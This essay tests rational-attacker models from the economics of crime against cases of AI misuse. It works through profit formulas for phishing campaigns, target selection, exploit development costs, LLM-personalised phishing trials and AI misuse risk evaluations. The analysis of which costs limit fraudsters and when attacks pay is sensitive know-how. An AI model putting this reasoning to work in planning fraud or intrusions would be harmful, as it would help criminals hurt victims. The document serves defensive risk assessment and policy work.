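# The Economics of AI Misuse: Testing Rational-Attacker Models Against Real Cases

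## What rational-attacker models are and how misuse data can test them

Companies that provide AI systems have to decide how much to spend on preventing misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others or break the law. Regulators have to decide how much spending to require. Both need to know more than what the system could do in the wrong hands, because the harm also depends on who wants to misuse it, how much money and effort that would take, and what else they could do with their time. A check that adds ten minutes to opening an account might deter a fraudster who needs five hundred accounts a week, but it would hardly affect an intelligence service.

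Any decision about protection involves an assumption, stated or not, about how attackers choose. A rational-attacker model is one way to state that assumption. In it, the attacker compares the expected gains and costs of the available options and takes the best one. The idea comes from the economics of crime, and security researchers had adapted it to the internet well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Records of AI misuse now provide new cases for testing it.

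### Becker's economics of crime

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker was driving to Columbia University, late for a student's oral exam. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalled weighing the chance of a parking ticket and the size of the fine against the price of parking in a lot, then parking illegally on the street. As he walked to the exam room, it occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar calculation, since how often it inspects and how much it fines should depend on how drivers like him calculate.

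He turned this into an article in 1968, which appeared again in a 1974 collection. There Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In symbols, the expected utility of an offence is

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, Y is the income from the offence, and U is the value the person puts on an outcome. Raising p or f lowers EU and should reduce offending. A better legal job should reduce it too, because the offender then gives up more by turning to crime.

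The formula also separates the certainty of punishment from its severity. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 20% chance of a $500 fine both cost $100 on average, so someone indifferent to risk would treat them alike. Someone who likes risk would prefer the smaller chance of the bigger fine, so the smaller, more likely fine deters that person more. Becker cited studies of seven American felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment, and concluded that offenders on balance like risk. That conclusion depends on the formula being right, because offenders who have no idea how long sentences are would produce the same pattern. Either way, the distinction matters for an AI company, which cannot fine or imprison anyone. Its harshest penalty is usually closing an account, so most of its influence has to come from the chance of detection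 and the cost of getting and using the service.

Becker's main question was how much enforcement to buy. He added up the losses to society as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b · p · f · O

Here O is the number of offences, D the net damage they do, and C the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of the punishments, with b converting the offender's cost into society's. Because police, courts and prisons cost money, the lowest total cost normally leaves some crime in place, whereas a state that cared only about deterrence would push p close to 1 and set f above any possible gain. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit. Answering that requires knowing how steeply O falls as p rises, which an attacker model is meant to estimate.

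### Offenders short of time and information

Becker denied that his approach required perfect knowledge or extremely fast calculation, but the offender in his equations can still seem to calculate gains and losses very carefully. The criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke wanted a model closer to how burglars and robbers decide. Their rational choice perspective grew out of their review, *Modeling offenders' decisions* (Clarke and Cornish, 1985), and a conference held that year in Cambridge. *The Reasoning Criminal* (Cornish and Clarke, 2017; first edition 1986) starts from the assumption that offenders seek some benefit from crime and make choices, however rudimentary, to get it, within the limits of their time, ability and information.

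The studies in that volume found evidence both for and against rational offending. Many robberies were impulsive. But some robbers avoided burglary because they were afraid of meeting the householder, which is reasoning about risk, though hardly a calculation of expected utility. The editors concluded that offenders behave in a broadly rational way, but that the economists' formula does not describe how they actually think.

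Cornish and Clarke also insisted on modelling one kind of crime at a time. They considered even residential burglary too broad, since burglars in middle-class suburbs, public housing and wealthy enclaves differ in motive and method. By that standard, "AI misuse" is far too broad, and a good model of a romance scammer may be useless for someone who breaks into company networks. Cornish and Clarke separated the decision to take up a form of crime, which can take months or years and depends on a person's whole situation, from the decisions made during a single offence, which are quick and depend mostly on the immediate circumstances. An AI tool could affect only one of these. For example, it might change how working fraudsters write their messages without tempting anyone new into fraud.

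Drawing on environmental psychology, Wortley objected that situations can create the wish to offend as well as the chance, by prompting, pressuring, permitting or provoking someone who had no such plan. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, replied that this applies to particular settings and crimes, not to most offending. They may be right about burglary, but it is less clear for an image generator built into a social network. There, a user might make a degrading picture of a real person largely because the tool is one click away, and weigh the consequences late or not at all.

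### Three claims that people often confuse

"Attackers are rational" can mean at least three different things, and people often offer evidence for one of them as if it supported another.

The weakest version of the rational-attacker model is that attackers respond to incentives. If an attack becomes more expensive, slower or riskier, some attackers will do less of it or do something else. This is compatible with any motive. Becker's lecture allows for people who are "selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic", and a stalker who gives up after the fifth banned account has responded to an incentive, though not a financial one. But if every motive counts, someone can find a reason for any act after the event, so the claim is testable only when an analyst names the motive beforehand and predicts how a change in expense, time or risk will affect what attackers do.

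Saying that attackers maximise profit is a much stronger claim. It means that they consider only money and choose the option with the highest expected profit, which is the takings weighted by their probability, minus all costs, including the expected cost of getting caught. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research built a theory of cybercrime on a slightly weaker assumption. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, required only that attacks be profitable on average, counting the failures. An attacker can meet that condition without finding the best option, but it still rules out many attacks. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing bank passwords from the name of the customer's dog. This may open an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

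Another claim is that attackers use every capability that exists. Security engineers have long assumed this, and Herley quotes a textbook principle that an intruder will use "any available means of penetration". The assumption is sensible for a single valuable target with a determined enemy, and Herley accepts it for high-assurance settings, but he objects to applying it to everybody. With two billion internet users, even two million attackers would each have a thousand users to target. If a defence with one gap were as bad as no defence, the many people who ignore security advice would suffer constantly, which they don't.

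Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, tested this last claim using attacks that the security company Symantec had recorded on more than a million computers. It took more than two years before a computer that had been attacked once was more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than a repeat of the old one, which is longer than we would expect if attackers exploited every flaw they could. Allodi and colleagues interpret this as rational, because building a new attack takes work and mass attackers can keep using the old one while enough machines remain vulnerable. Habit or ignorance could explain the delay equally well. But their model also predicts that attackers will choose flaws that are easy to exploit, and that prediction is a better test than the delay. The result covers only mass attacks, and the paper cites earlier work on chip-and-PIN card fraud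 in which criminals updated their methods rapidly.

The claims can contradict each other. A profit maximiser doesn't use a capability that costs more than it brings in, so wherever such capabilities exist, "maximises profit" and "uses everything" cannot both be true. Refuting one claim also doesn't establish another. A criminal who ignores a powerful AI model is a counterexample to "uses everything", but he may have calculated that using the model would be unprofitable, or he may never have heard of it.

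The difference matters when setting a budget. If attackers respond to incentives, it can be worth paying for friction (added time, money or effort that makes misuse less worthwhile but not impossible). If they use whatever capabilities are available, partial measures do little more than delay misuse, and the question becomes whether the company should release the capability at all.

### The attackers and their tools

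Each claim probably fits some attackers better than others. Volume fraudsters send much the same message to huge numbers of people, and their costs barely rise with each extra target. Skilled intruders put work into each victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that they therefore need victims worth more than average and a way to identify them. State services spy, sabotage or spread propaganda on a government's budget, so their operations don't have to make money. Ideologues want to advance a cause, in the worst case through mass violence. Harassers want to hurt, control or humiliate particular people, often people they know.

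The same tool can appeal to these groups for different reasons. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, expect financially motivated attackers to adopt AI where it cuts costs, states and political groups where it lets them run many operations at once, and opportunists where it saves them from having to learn a skill. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), similarly treats a criminal group and a state that both automate the search for software flaws as separate threats, since they would use the flaws differently.

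A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code, in reply to a request. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its outputs as actions. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how this works in programming. The model produces a command such as "read this file" or "write this file", the software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished. The user can leave many of the steps to the agent.

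A safeguard is any measure by an AI provider that prevents, slows or detects misuse. Examples include the model's trained refusals, identity checks, account bans and classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse. Providers increasingly stack several safeguards so that one failure does less damage. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker with stolen access uses the service through someone else's account, session or API key. An API key is a credential that lets software call the service, and its owner is charged for the use.

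The measures a provider runs on its own servers don't apply to an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as representing the strength of the connections inside the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's supervision, and there is no account to ban. According to the November 2025 update, such models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

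Attackers may not need to handle any of this themselves. Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools, access and support to people who could not build them. Hughes and colleagues trace it to early sellers of hacking tools, whose buyers couldn't get them to work. A side trade in helping those buyers developed, and eventually selling the working service paid better than selling the tool. A fraudster today might benefit from a supplier's use of a language model without using one themselves.

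### Where the evidence comes from

Three kinds of records provide evidence about how attackers make choices. Misuse disclosures, in which AI companies describe accounts or operations they caught misusing their models, can cover any type of attacker, from harassers to state services, but only those who used that company's service and whom its staff noticed and chose to write about. Criminal forums and chat channels cover people who buy, sell, boast and ask for help in semi-public. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues, who had more than 100 million posts and messages to draw on, limit their study to the cybercrime underground and leave out serious organised crime and states. Incident databases and loss records, such as victims' complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, cover attackers of every type whose victims noticed and reported the harm, but often don't show who the attackers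 were or whether they used AI.

Testing each of the three claims requires different evidence from these records. To test whether attackers respond to incentives, an analyst needs a change, such as a wave of bans or a jump in price, and a record of what the same people did before and after it. To test whether they maximise profit, the analyst needs revenue and costs for the same operation, along with some idea of the alternatives the attackers passed over. The claim that attackers use everything is the easiest to refute, because it takes only one capability that has long been cheap and available but that attackers still don't use.

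Analysts have to make each prediction before they look at the data. Cornish and Clarke warned that interviews with offenders can put a "largely fictional gloss of rationality" on what happened, because the researcher wants reasons and the offender is willing to provide them. An analyst reading a company's account of a scam can add the same gloss without interviewing the scammer. As a partial remedy, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft suggests that developers document how their past risk predictions compare with the actual impact of similar models, where that information is available.

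## State the assumed attacker as a profit calculation

An analyst who wants to make predictions before looking at the data needs a model specific enough to be wrong. For attackers who are after money, a simple one is the balance sheet of a single campaign:

profit = N·p·v·(1 − s) − N·c − F − q·L

N is the number of targets, and p is the success rate, or the share of targets who lose money. Each success brings in v, but the attacker loses a share s of that in cashing out, which means turning what he has stolen into money he can spend, because helpers take a cut and banks reverse transfers. The cost per target is c, and F is the fixed cost, which he pays once however many people he targets. The chance of punishment is q and the loss from it is L, so q·L corresponds to the conviction term in Becker's formula.

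The attacker goes ahead with a profitable campaign only if it would earn more than the best alternative use of the same time and money, which might be a different scam or an ordinary job.

The formula treats the terms as independent, although they affect each other. Herley points out that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide, so they attract defenders and rival criminals. A bigger N therefore tends to raise q and lower p. An analyst can add such links where data exist, but the simple version is enough to show which terms matter most.

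### An invented phishing campaign

Phishing means sending messages that impersonate someone trustworthy to get money, passwords or access. As an invented example, suppose a crew emails 10,000 people and 0.1% of them fall for it, losing $500 each. The crew loses 40% of the takings to cashing out. Each email costs $0.05, the fixed cost is $1,000, and the expected cost of punishment (q·L) is $500.

| Case | Victims | Takings after cashing out | All costs | Profit |
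|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost per email falls to $0.01 | 10 | $3,000 | $1,600 | $1,400 |
| Success rate doubles to 0.2% | 20 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Success rate doubles, but the crew can cash out only ten victims and sends 5,000 emails | 10 | $3,000 | $1,750 | $1,250 |

Making the emails 80% cheaper adds only $400 to the profit, because emails were a small part of the costs. Doubling the success rate adds far more, but only if the crew can cash out more than ten victims. Otherwise, the best it can do is find its ten victims with half as many emails, which saves $250.

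In that last case, cashing out is the binding cost, meaning the step or resource that limits the attacker's output. Making other steps cheaper changes little. One way to find the binding cost is to compare what the crew would pay to relax each limit. With the doubled success rate, another victim takes 500 more emails, which cost $25, and yields $300. The crew should therefore be willing to pay up to $275 for the capacity to cash out one more victim, or $2,750 for ten more. Free emails would save it $250 in total.

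Real fraud has had this kind of bottleneck. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves with stolen bank passwords have needed money mules, people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly. A mule can handle one or two transfers before they start to bounce. Herley concluded that recruiting mules, rather than stealing passwords, limited this fraud, and that this explained why stolen credentials sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

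Lukošiūtė and Swanda found signs of a different bottleneck in phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw phishing drop suddenly after March 2023 and attributed this to the closure of Freenom, which had given away web domains. If losing free domains hurts phishers that much, writing emails was probably not what limited them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that criminals may have been adopting language models slowly and that the increase was still to come.

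A small saving can still change a decision. Suppose the crew could earn $1,200 from another scam in the same time. It would reject phishing at a profit of $1,000 but choose it at $1,400, even though the cheaper emails bring in no extra victims. So an AI tool that does little to increase the output of working criminals might still lead some people to take up a form of crime they had passed over.

### What phishing trials have measured

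Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether language models could raise the success rate by writing spear phishing emails, which are tailored to the recipient. They sent emails to 101 people and counted who clicked on the link. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human help.

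The 101 participants were split into four groups, so the 12% is about three people. Unlike a criminal's targets, they had signed up for a study, expected targeted marketing emails, and had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field. The finding that AI matched the experts is more useful than the rates themselves, because these conditions were the same for every group.

A much larger trial found lower click rates and a different ranking. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing awareness training. Generic emails got 3.9% of recipients to click, whether a person or a language model had written them, so fluent writing alone made no difference. Emails personalised by language models got 10.0%, and those personalised by people got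 24.2%. The automated personalisation cost about $0.03 per email. The team modelled an unambitious attacker, who ran freely downloadable models on his own machines and read only the first five search results for each address, so 10.0% is probably a low estimate of what AI can achieve.

Neither trial measured what share of clicks lead to a loss. If that share is the same for every kind of email, the university results would raise the invented crew's success rate from 0.1% to about 0.26% and its cost per email from $0.05 to $0.08. Its profit would rise from $1,000 to $5,500, or to about $1,190 if the crew can cash out only ten victims. The same technology would therefore add $4,500 to one crew's profit and about $190 to the other's, and we can't tell from click rates which crew is typical.

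On the same assumption, the human-written emails bring in about $1.10 more per target than the AI versions. They would be the better choice for a crew whose writers take ten minutes over each email and cost less than about $6.60 an hour, which is possible in many countries. But 10,000 such emails would take nearly 1,700 hours to write, so labour would soon limit how many the crew could send.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) calculated in their journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Such a ratio is very sensitive to the starting profit, and a 50-fold increase could take a crew from $20 to $1,000 or from $20,000 to $1 million. The starting profit may well be low, since the paper cites a 2016 simulation in which phishing was so unprofitable that only people with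 a strong taste for risk would take it up.

### Who is worth attacking

The calculation so far assumes that every target costs the same to attack and looks the same to the attacker. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets much less than doubles the total cost, or C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), as in volume fraud. Most types of attack are not scalable because they take human effort for each victim, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets.

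That is why skilled intruders need victims with a high v. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that this value must be concentrated in a few people and visible from outside. Wealth fits, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. But this concentration also means that the targeted attacker should ignore nearly everyone. Consistent with this, Czybik and colleagues cite a security company's estimate that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches.

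Herley classed spear phishing as non-scalable because somebody had to research each target. An automated profile and email together cost three cents, so the opening message now scales. The later steps, such as keeping up a conversation with the victim and moving the money, may still not scale.

Attackers also have to work out which targets will pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treated this as a problem of false positives. Call a target viable if an attack on them would yield a net gain G, and suppose that an attack on anybody else loses its cost C. If d is the share of viable people in the population, attacking everyone pays only when

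d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred is a viable target, attacking everyone is profitable only when a success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs. Otherwise, the attacker must choose targets using whatever clues he can see, and he will attack some people who aren't viable and skip some who are.

The attacker's results get worse quickly as viable targets become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker is fairly good at telling viable targets from other people. If one person in ten is viable, his most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the viable targets. If one in a hundred is, it reaches only 34%, because pursuing the rest would cost more in failed attacks than it would gain. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. Many people who would fall for a scam escape it because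 the scammer can't find them cheaply enough.

A small budget makes attackers even more cautious. Suppose each attack costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, with a payoff large enough to make attacks profitable on average. Someone who starts with $10,000 can afford 500 attacks and has a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. Even the invented phishing crew, which expects ten victims and needs seven to cover its costs, would lose money about one time in eight. A criminal who turns down a gamble with a positive expected profit may only be avoiding ruin, but an analyst could easily mistake this for irrationality.

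Herley used this to explain why advance-fee scammers, who ask victims to pay fees to release a fortune that doesn't exist, so often mention Nigeria. In a collection of such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although "Nigerian scam" is a familiar phrase and a scammer can claim to be from anywhere. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence, and the scammer wastes that work if the person becomes suspicious and drops out. An absurd story puts such people off at the start and leaves the few who might pay.

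Herley offered this explanation without data on which emails make money. *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a comment published by Cognition and Culture, suggests that the familiar emails might come mostly from beginners who copy an old format and rarely succeed, while a few more skilled scammers do better with other stories. Language models may help to decide between the two explanations. If a model can carry on the correspondence for pennies, a false positive costs much less, so scammers who had been screening out sceptics should switch to more believable openings, while beginners who were only copying would have no such reason to change. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also warn researchers that tests of how convincing an AI-written email is may measure something that scammers who screen out sceptics don't want.

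### When a new attack is worth building

Fixed costs affect timing as well as profit. Allodi and colleagues turned the idea that mass attackers put off building new attacks into a formula. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. An attacker who already has one that works should wait this long before paying for another:

T* = (1/δ) · log[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · (θ′ − θ) · N ]

Here C is the cost of building the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, λ is the rate at which owners fix their machines, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future money. Of N machines, the attacker can reach a share θ with his existing exploits and θ′ once he adds the new one. He waits longer if C is higher, and less if r is higher or the new exploit lets him reach more additional machines.

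If two flaws are in the same version of the same program, the second exploit reaches nobody new, so θ′ equals θ. Attackers should then use only one exploit per version. To test this, Allodi and colleagues sorted pairs of successive attacks in the Symantec records. Pairs that repeated the same exploit were the most common in every category of software, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same one. Pairs that exploited two flaws in the same version should have been the rarest, and for browser plug-ins they were, but the result for servers was unclear.

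The prediction failed for Internet Explorer because of a single pair of flaws. The published exploit for one was the exploit for the other with the code rearranged and the variables renamed. The second exploit took almost no work to build, and the model allows for a second exploit in that case.

This is suggestive but not strong evidence about motives. The full statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues also name two other possible causes. Very few people may have the skill to write reliable exploits, or criminals may struggle to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack. They consider a shortage of skill unlikely because several sellers compete in underground markets. Most mass attackers get their exploits from such shared sources instead of writing them, so the "attacker" in the model represents a whole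 market.

The data are from 2013 or earlier, when an exploit took a lot of expert labour. Language models that write code lower C, which shortens the wait given by the formula. As C approaches zero, attackers in the model can add new exploits whenever they like, as security engineers traditionally assumed. The theory therefore predicts that attackers will speed up if exploits get cheaper, and repeating the Symantec study on recent data could show whether they have.

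### Obscure software and individual victims

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that cheap machine reading and programming let attackers tailor an attack to each victim and still reach a great many. They started from a simple sum:

value = (profit per exploit) × (number of users affected) − (cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit)

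A program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. They have also treated all victims alike. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, suits this approach because nearly everybody wants their files back. Some victims would pay much more to keep a particular secret, but finding that secret used to require a person to read their files. A language model makes it cheaper both to find flaws in obscure software and to work out what each victim would pay for.

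Carlini and colleagues then tested whether this would pay at early 2025 prices. They had a model examine 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported problems in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 were real and three were serious. The model's fees came to $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. For comparison, companies with millions of users pay an average bounty of $501 for reports of such flaws. Carlini and colleagues judged the attack very unlikely to be profitable.

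The fees may not have been the main obstacle. The three serious flaws together exposed fewer than 3,000 users, so the attacker needs a little over nine cents from each to cover the $270. That is a small amount if he has a way to turn access into money. But he also has to pay for checking 54 reports, about two-thirds of which are false alarms, and for cashing out a few thousand scattered victims. The paper predicts that models will take over the checking. It includes the cost of cashing out in its "profit per exploit", so the calculation can't show whether cashing out is the main obstacle.

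The experiments on individual victims used half a million public emails from employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A conventional search tool found a little over 300 passwords for $1.50, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. Language models found more than 600, and over 95% of what they flagged was correct, but they cost $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues put the break-even at about $0.40 per password, assuming that weeding out false alarms costs nothing. A more capable model also found that one employee was having an affair with a colleague, without being told to look for affairs. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

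Other searches were even less economical. A model searched a million images from the web at about a cent each and found 12 that contained sensitive financial information, at a cost of more than $800 per image found. In contrast, operating a bank's website through a victim's browser cost $3, although the real bank's second confirmation step would have stopped the transfer. The same instructions also worked on five differently built test servers, a kind of adaptation that used to need a programmer for each server. The model set up the theft of login passwords on all five and failed only to restart one of them.

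These are 2025 prices, so they are now best treated as upper limits. According to the paper, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 had been at launch and cost less than a hundredth as much. Price cuts on that scale will make an attack profitable if model fees are the obstacle, but they will do much less if the obstacle is collecting blackmail money without getting caught.

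Cheaper attacks may also change who commits them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev argue that AI lowers the skill that cybercrime requires and raises its returns, so more people should take it up and existing groups should diversify. They also expect a few large organisations to sell AI-based services to most other criminals. They offer no data, and they don't consider that newcomers would compete for the same victims and the same mules, which would lower p and raise s until some of them gave up.

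### Five predictions

An analyst can test the profit calculation by checking five predictions against records of real misuse. Each prediction is falsifiable if the analyst first identifies the attacker's likely costs and alternatives.

1. Attackers adopt AI where it relieves a binding cost. They may use a free chatbot for anything, so the test is where they put money and sustained effort, and whether their output rises as a result. It would count against the prediction if crews that were short of mules or web domains kept paying for better AI writing while doing nothing about the shortage.

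2. The cheapest adequate tool wins, whether or not it uses AI. A template that works is good enough, and so is a low-paid writer. Attackers who regularly paid more for an AI tool than for an older method with the same results would be evidence against this. So would attackers who kept to expensive manual work when they knew of a cheaper AI tool that did it equally well.

3. Effort follows the value of the target. As AI makes personalisation cheaper, ordinary people will receive tailored messages too, so a personal detail in an email is no longer a sign of effort. Hours of human attention and money spent per victim are better measures. The prediction fails if profit-seeking attackers spread these evenly over rich and poor targets whose value they could see beforehand.

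4. Attackers switch when prices or bans change. After a price rise or a wave of account closures, they should move to another model, another method or another line of work, whichever is now most profitable. Evidence against this would be a group that went on paying the higher price, or kept reopening accounts at growing expense, when it knew of an equally good and cheaper substitute. Testing this requires following the same people before and after the change.

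5. Lower costs bring in new entrants. A rise in the number of attacks doesn't show this, because experienced criminals might simply be doing more. The evidence has to be about people with no earlier record of the offence. If their number stayed flat for years after cheap and capable tools became widely known, while the takings held up, the prediction would be wrong, and something other than cost would be keeping people out.

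## Identify the attacker that an AI risk assessment assumes

An analyst can apply the five predictions only after writing down the attacker's costs and alternatives. Few published assessments of AI misuse describe the attacker that fully. Most report a test score, an expected loss or a threshold, and readers have to work out what kind of attacker that number matters for.

The assumed attacker can be described by who he is, how skilled he is, how much money and time he has, what alternatives he has, and what would stop him. These details may be scattered through the document. For instance, a glossary may define "novice", while a formula shows which quantities change when AI improves and which stay fixed. An assessment that leaves out the attacker's budget in effect assumes that he can pay for anything, and one that leaves out his alternatives assumes that he can't do the job without AI.

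### Capability tests

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test a model for dangerous misuse. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare the performance of a group that has access to the model with that of a group that doesn't. This answers several of the five questions, because the researchers know the participants' background and the control group shows what such people can do without the model. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. Automated tests are easy to repeat and have broad coverage, but they imitate the back and forth of a real attempt poorly.

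In cybersecurity, the usual automated test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find text hidden in a practice system. Lukošiūtė and Swanda object that many papers present a solved challenge as direct evidence of risk. Such a paper leaves most of the five questions unanswered. It doesn't specify an attacker, the only limits on the budget are the test's settings, and there are no other tools to choose from. Concluding that the capability will cause harm then requires assuming that attackers use every capability that exists.

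Risk assessors normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how bad it will be. According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, choosing a benchmark identifies the hazard, and the score provides part of the frequency estimate. The rest depends on adoption, which they judge by cost, scale, ease of use and whether the tool helps attackers avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack.

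Lukošiūtė and Swanda support this with a precedent from machine learning. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a 2013 paper with more than 18,000 citations, started a large literature on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which criminals had used the mathematical techniques from that research to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask. To the two researchers, the steady phishing counts after ChatGPT's release seemed to fit the same pattern.

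They also tested their approach on their own case. They wrote 100 requests for help with individual steps of a cyberattack, most of which could also have come from an honest system administrator, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models agreed to help with 90% to 99% of the requests, and their answers were correct 33% of the time for Gemini, 52% for GPT-4 and 55% for Claude. Despite these scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate. The models helped people learn known techniques faster, but those people still needed technical knowledge, and the help neither cut costs much nor let users attack many more victims.

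That rating is the weaker part of their case. Lukošiūtė and Swanda didn't observe any attackers or measure any savings, so their estimates of adoption and impact are their own judgement. Someone with a different view of novices could use the same framework and rate the risk as high. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda say that an open-weight model without safety training would increase the concern if it answered far more of the questions correctly. Their argument about what capability tests leave out doesn't depend on the rating, though.

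### Which stages of an attack are expensive

Google DeepMind has tried to include attackers' costs in its tests. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or difficult. They propose tracking those costs with a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation. To fill the basket, they examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service (overwhelming a website with traffic).

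Rodriguez and colleagues divide each attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) and weaponization (preparing the malicious software) to the final theft or damage. To find out which stages cost most, they asked ten security experts at Google to estimate what it would take a security specialist of median skill at Google, working without AI, to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the Equifax breach. They converted the working days into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

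Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Some of the averages depend heavily on a single attack. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 if the SolarWinds espionage campaign is excluded.

Rodriguez and colleagues then chose 50 private challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hardest. It did best at avoiding detection (40%) and worst at exploiting software flaws (6%). They concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mostly added speed and scale. The model is long out of date, but a company can repeat the procedure with each new model.

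A stage can take up much of the budget without being the binding cost. The invented phishing crew could cash out only ten victims, so it would gain far more from extra capacity to cash out than from free emails. But emails made up 14% of its costs, which would make them a bottleneck under the 10% rule. The seven stages don't include laundering money or recruiting mules, so an analyst who applied the framework to fraud would have to add them. The framework suits espionage and sabotage better, because those attackers have what they want once they have stolen the files or stopped the machines.

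### Estimating the number of attackers and their losses

The non-profit SaferAI has built models that include the attackers themselves. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected annual loss from one kind of attack as

loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

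They did this for nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. To label the attackers, they borrowed a scale of "operational capacity" (OC) from the research organisation RAND. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) had drawn it up for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how to prevent the theft of an AI company's model weights. Each class describes a single operation against such a company, with these rough limits:

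| Class | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Routine operation by a leading state-level institution | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

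The figures can mislead when analysts use the labels for other crimes. Murray and colleagues give a worked example in which OC3 gangs attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. Each gang has ten members, as in RAND's definition, but makes about 200 attempts a year, each taking only four or five person-days. If a gang costs $100,000 a month to run, a figure they consider plausible, each attempt costs $6,000, far below RAND's ceiling of $1 million. Analysts can therefore infer something about a gang's skill and size from the label, but very little about what it would spend on one victim.

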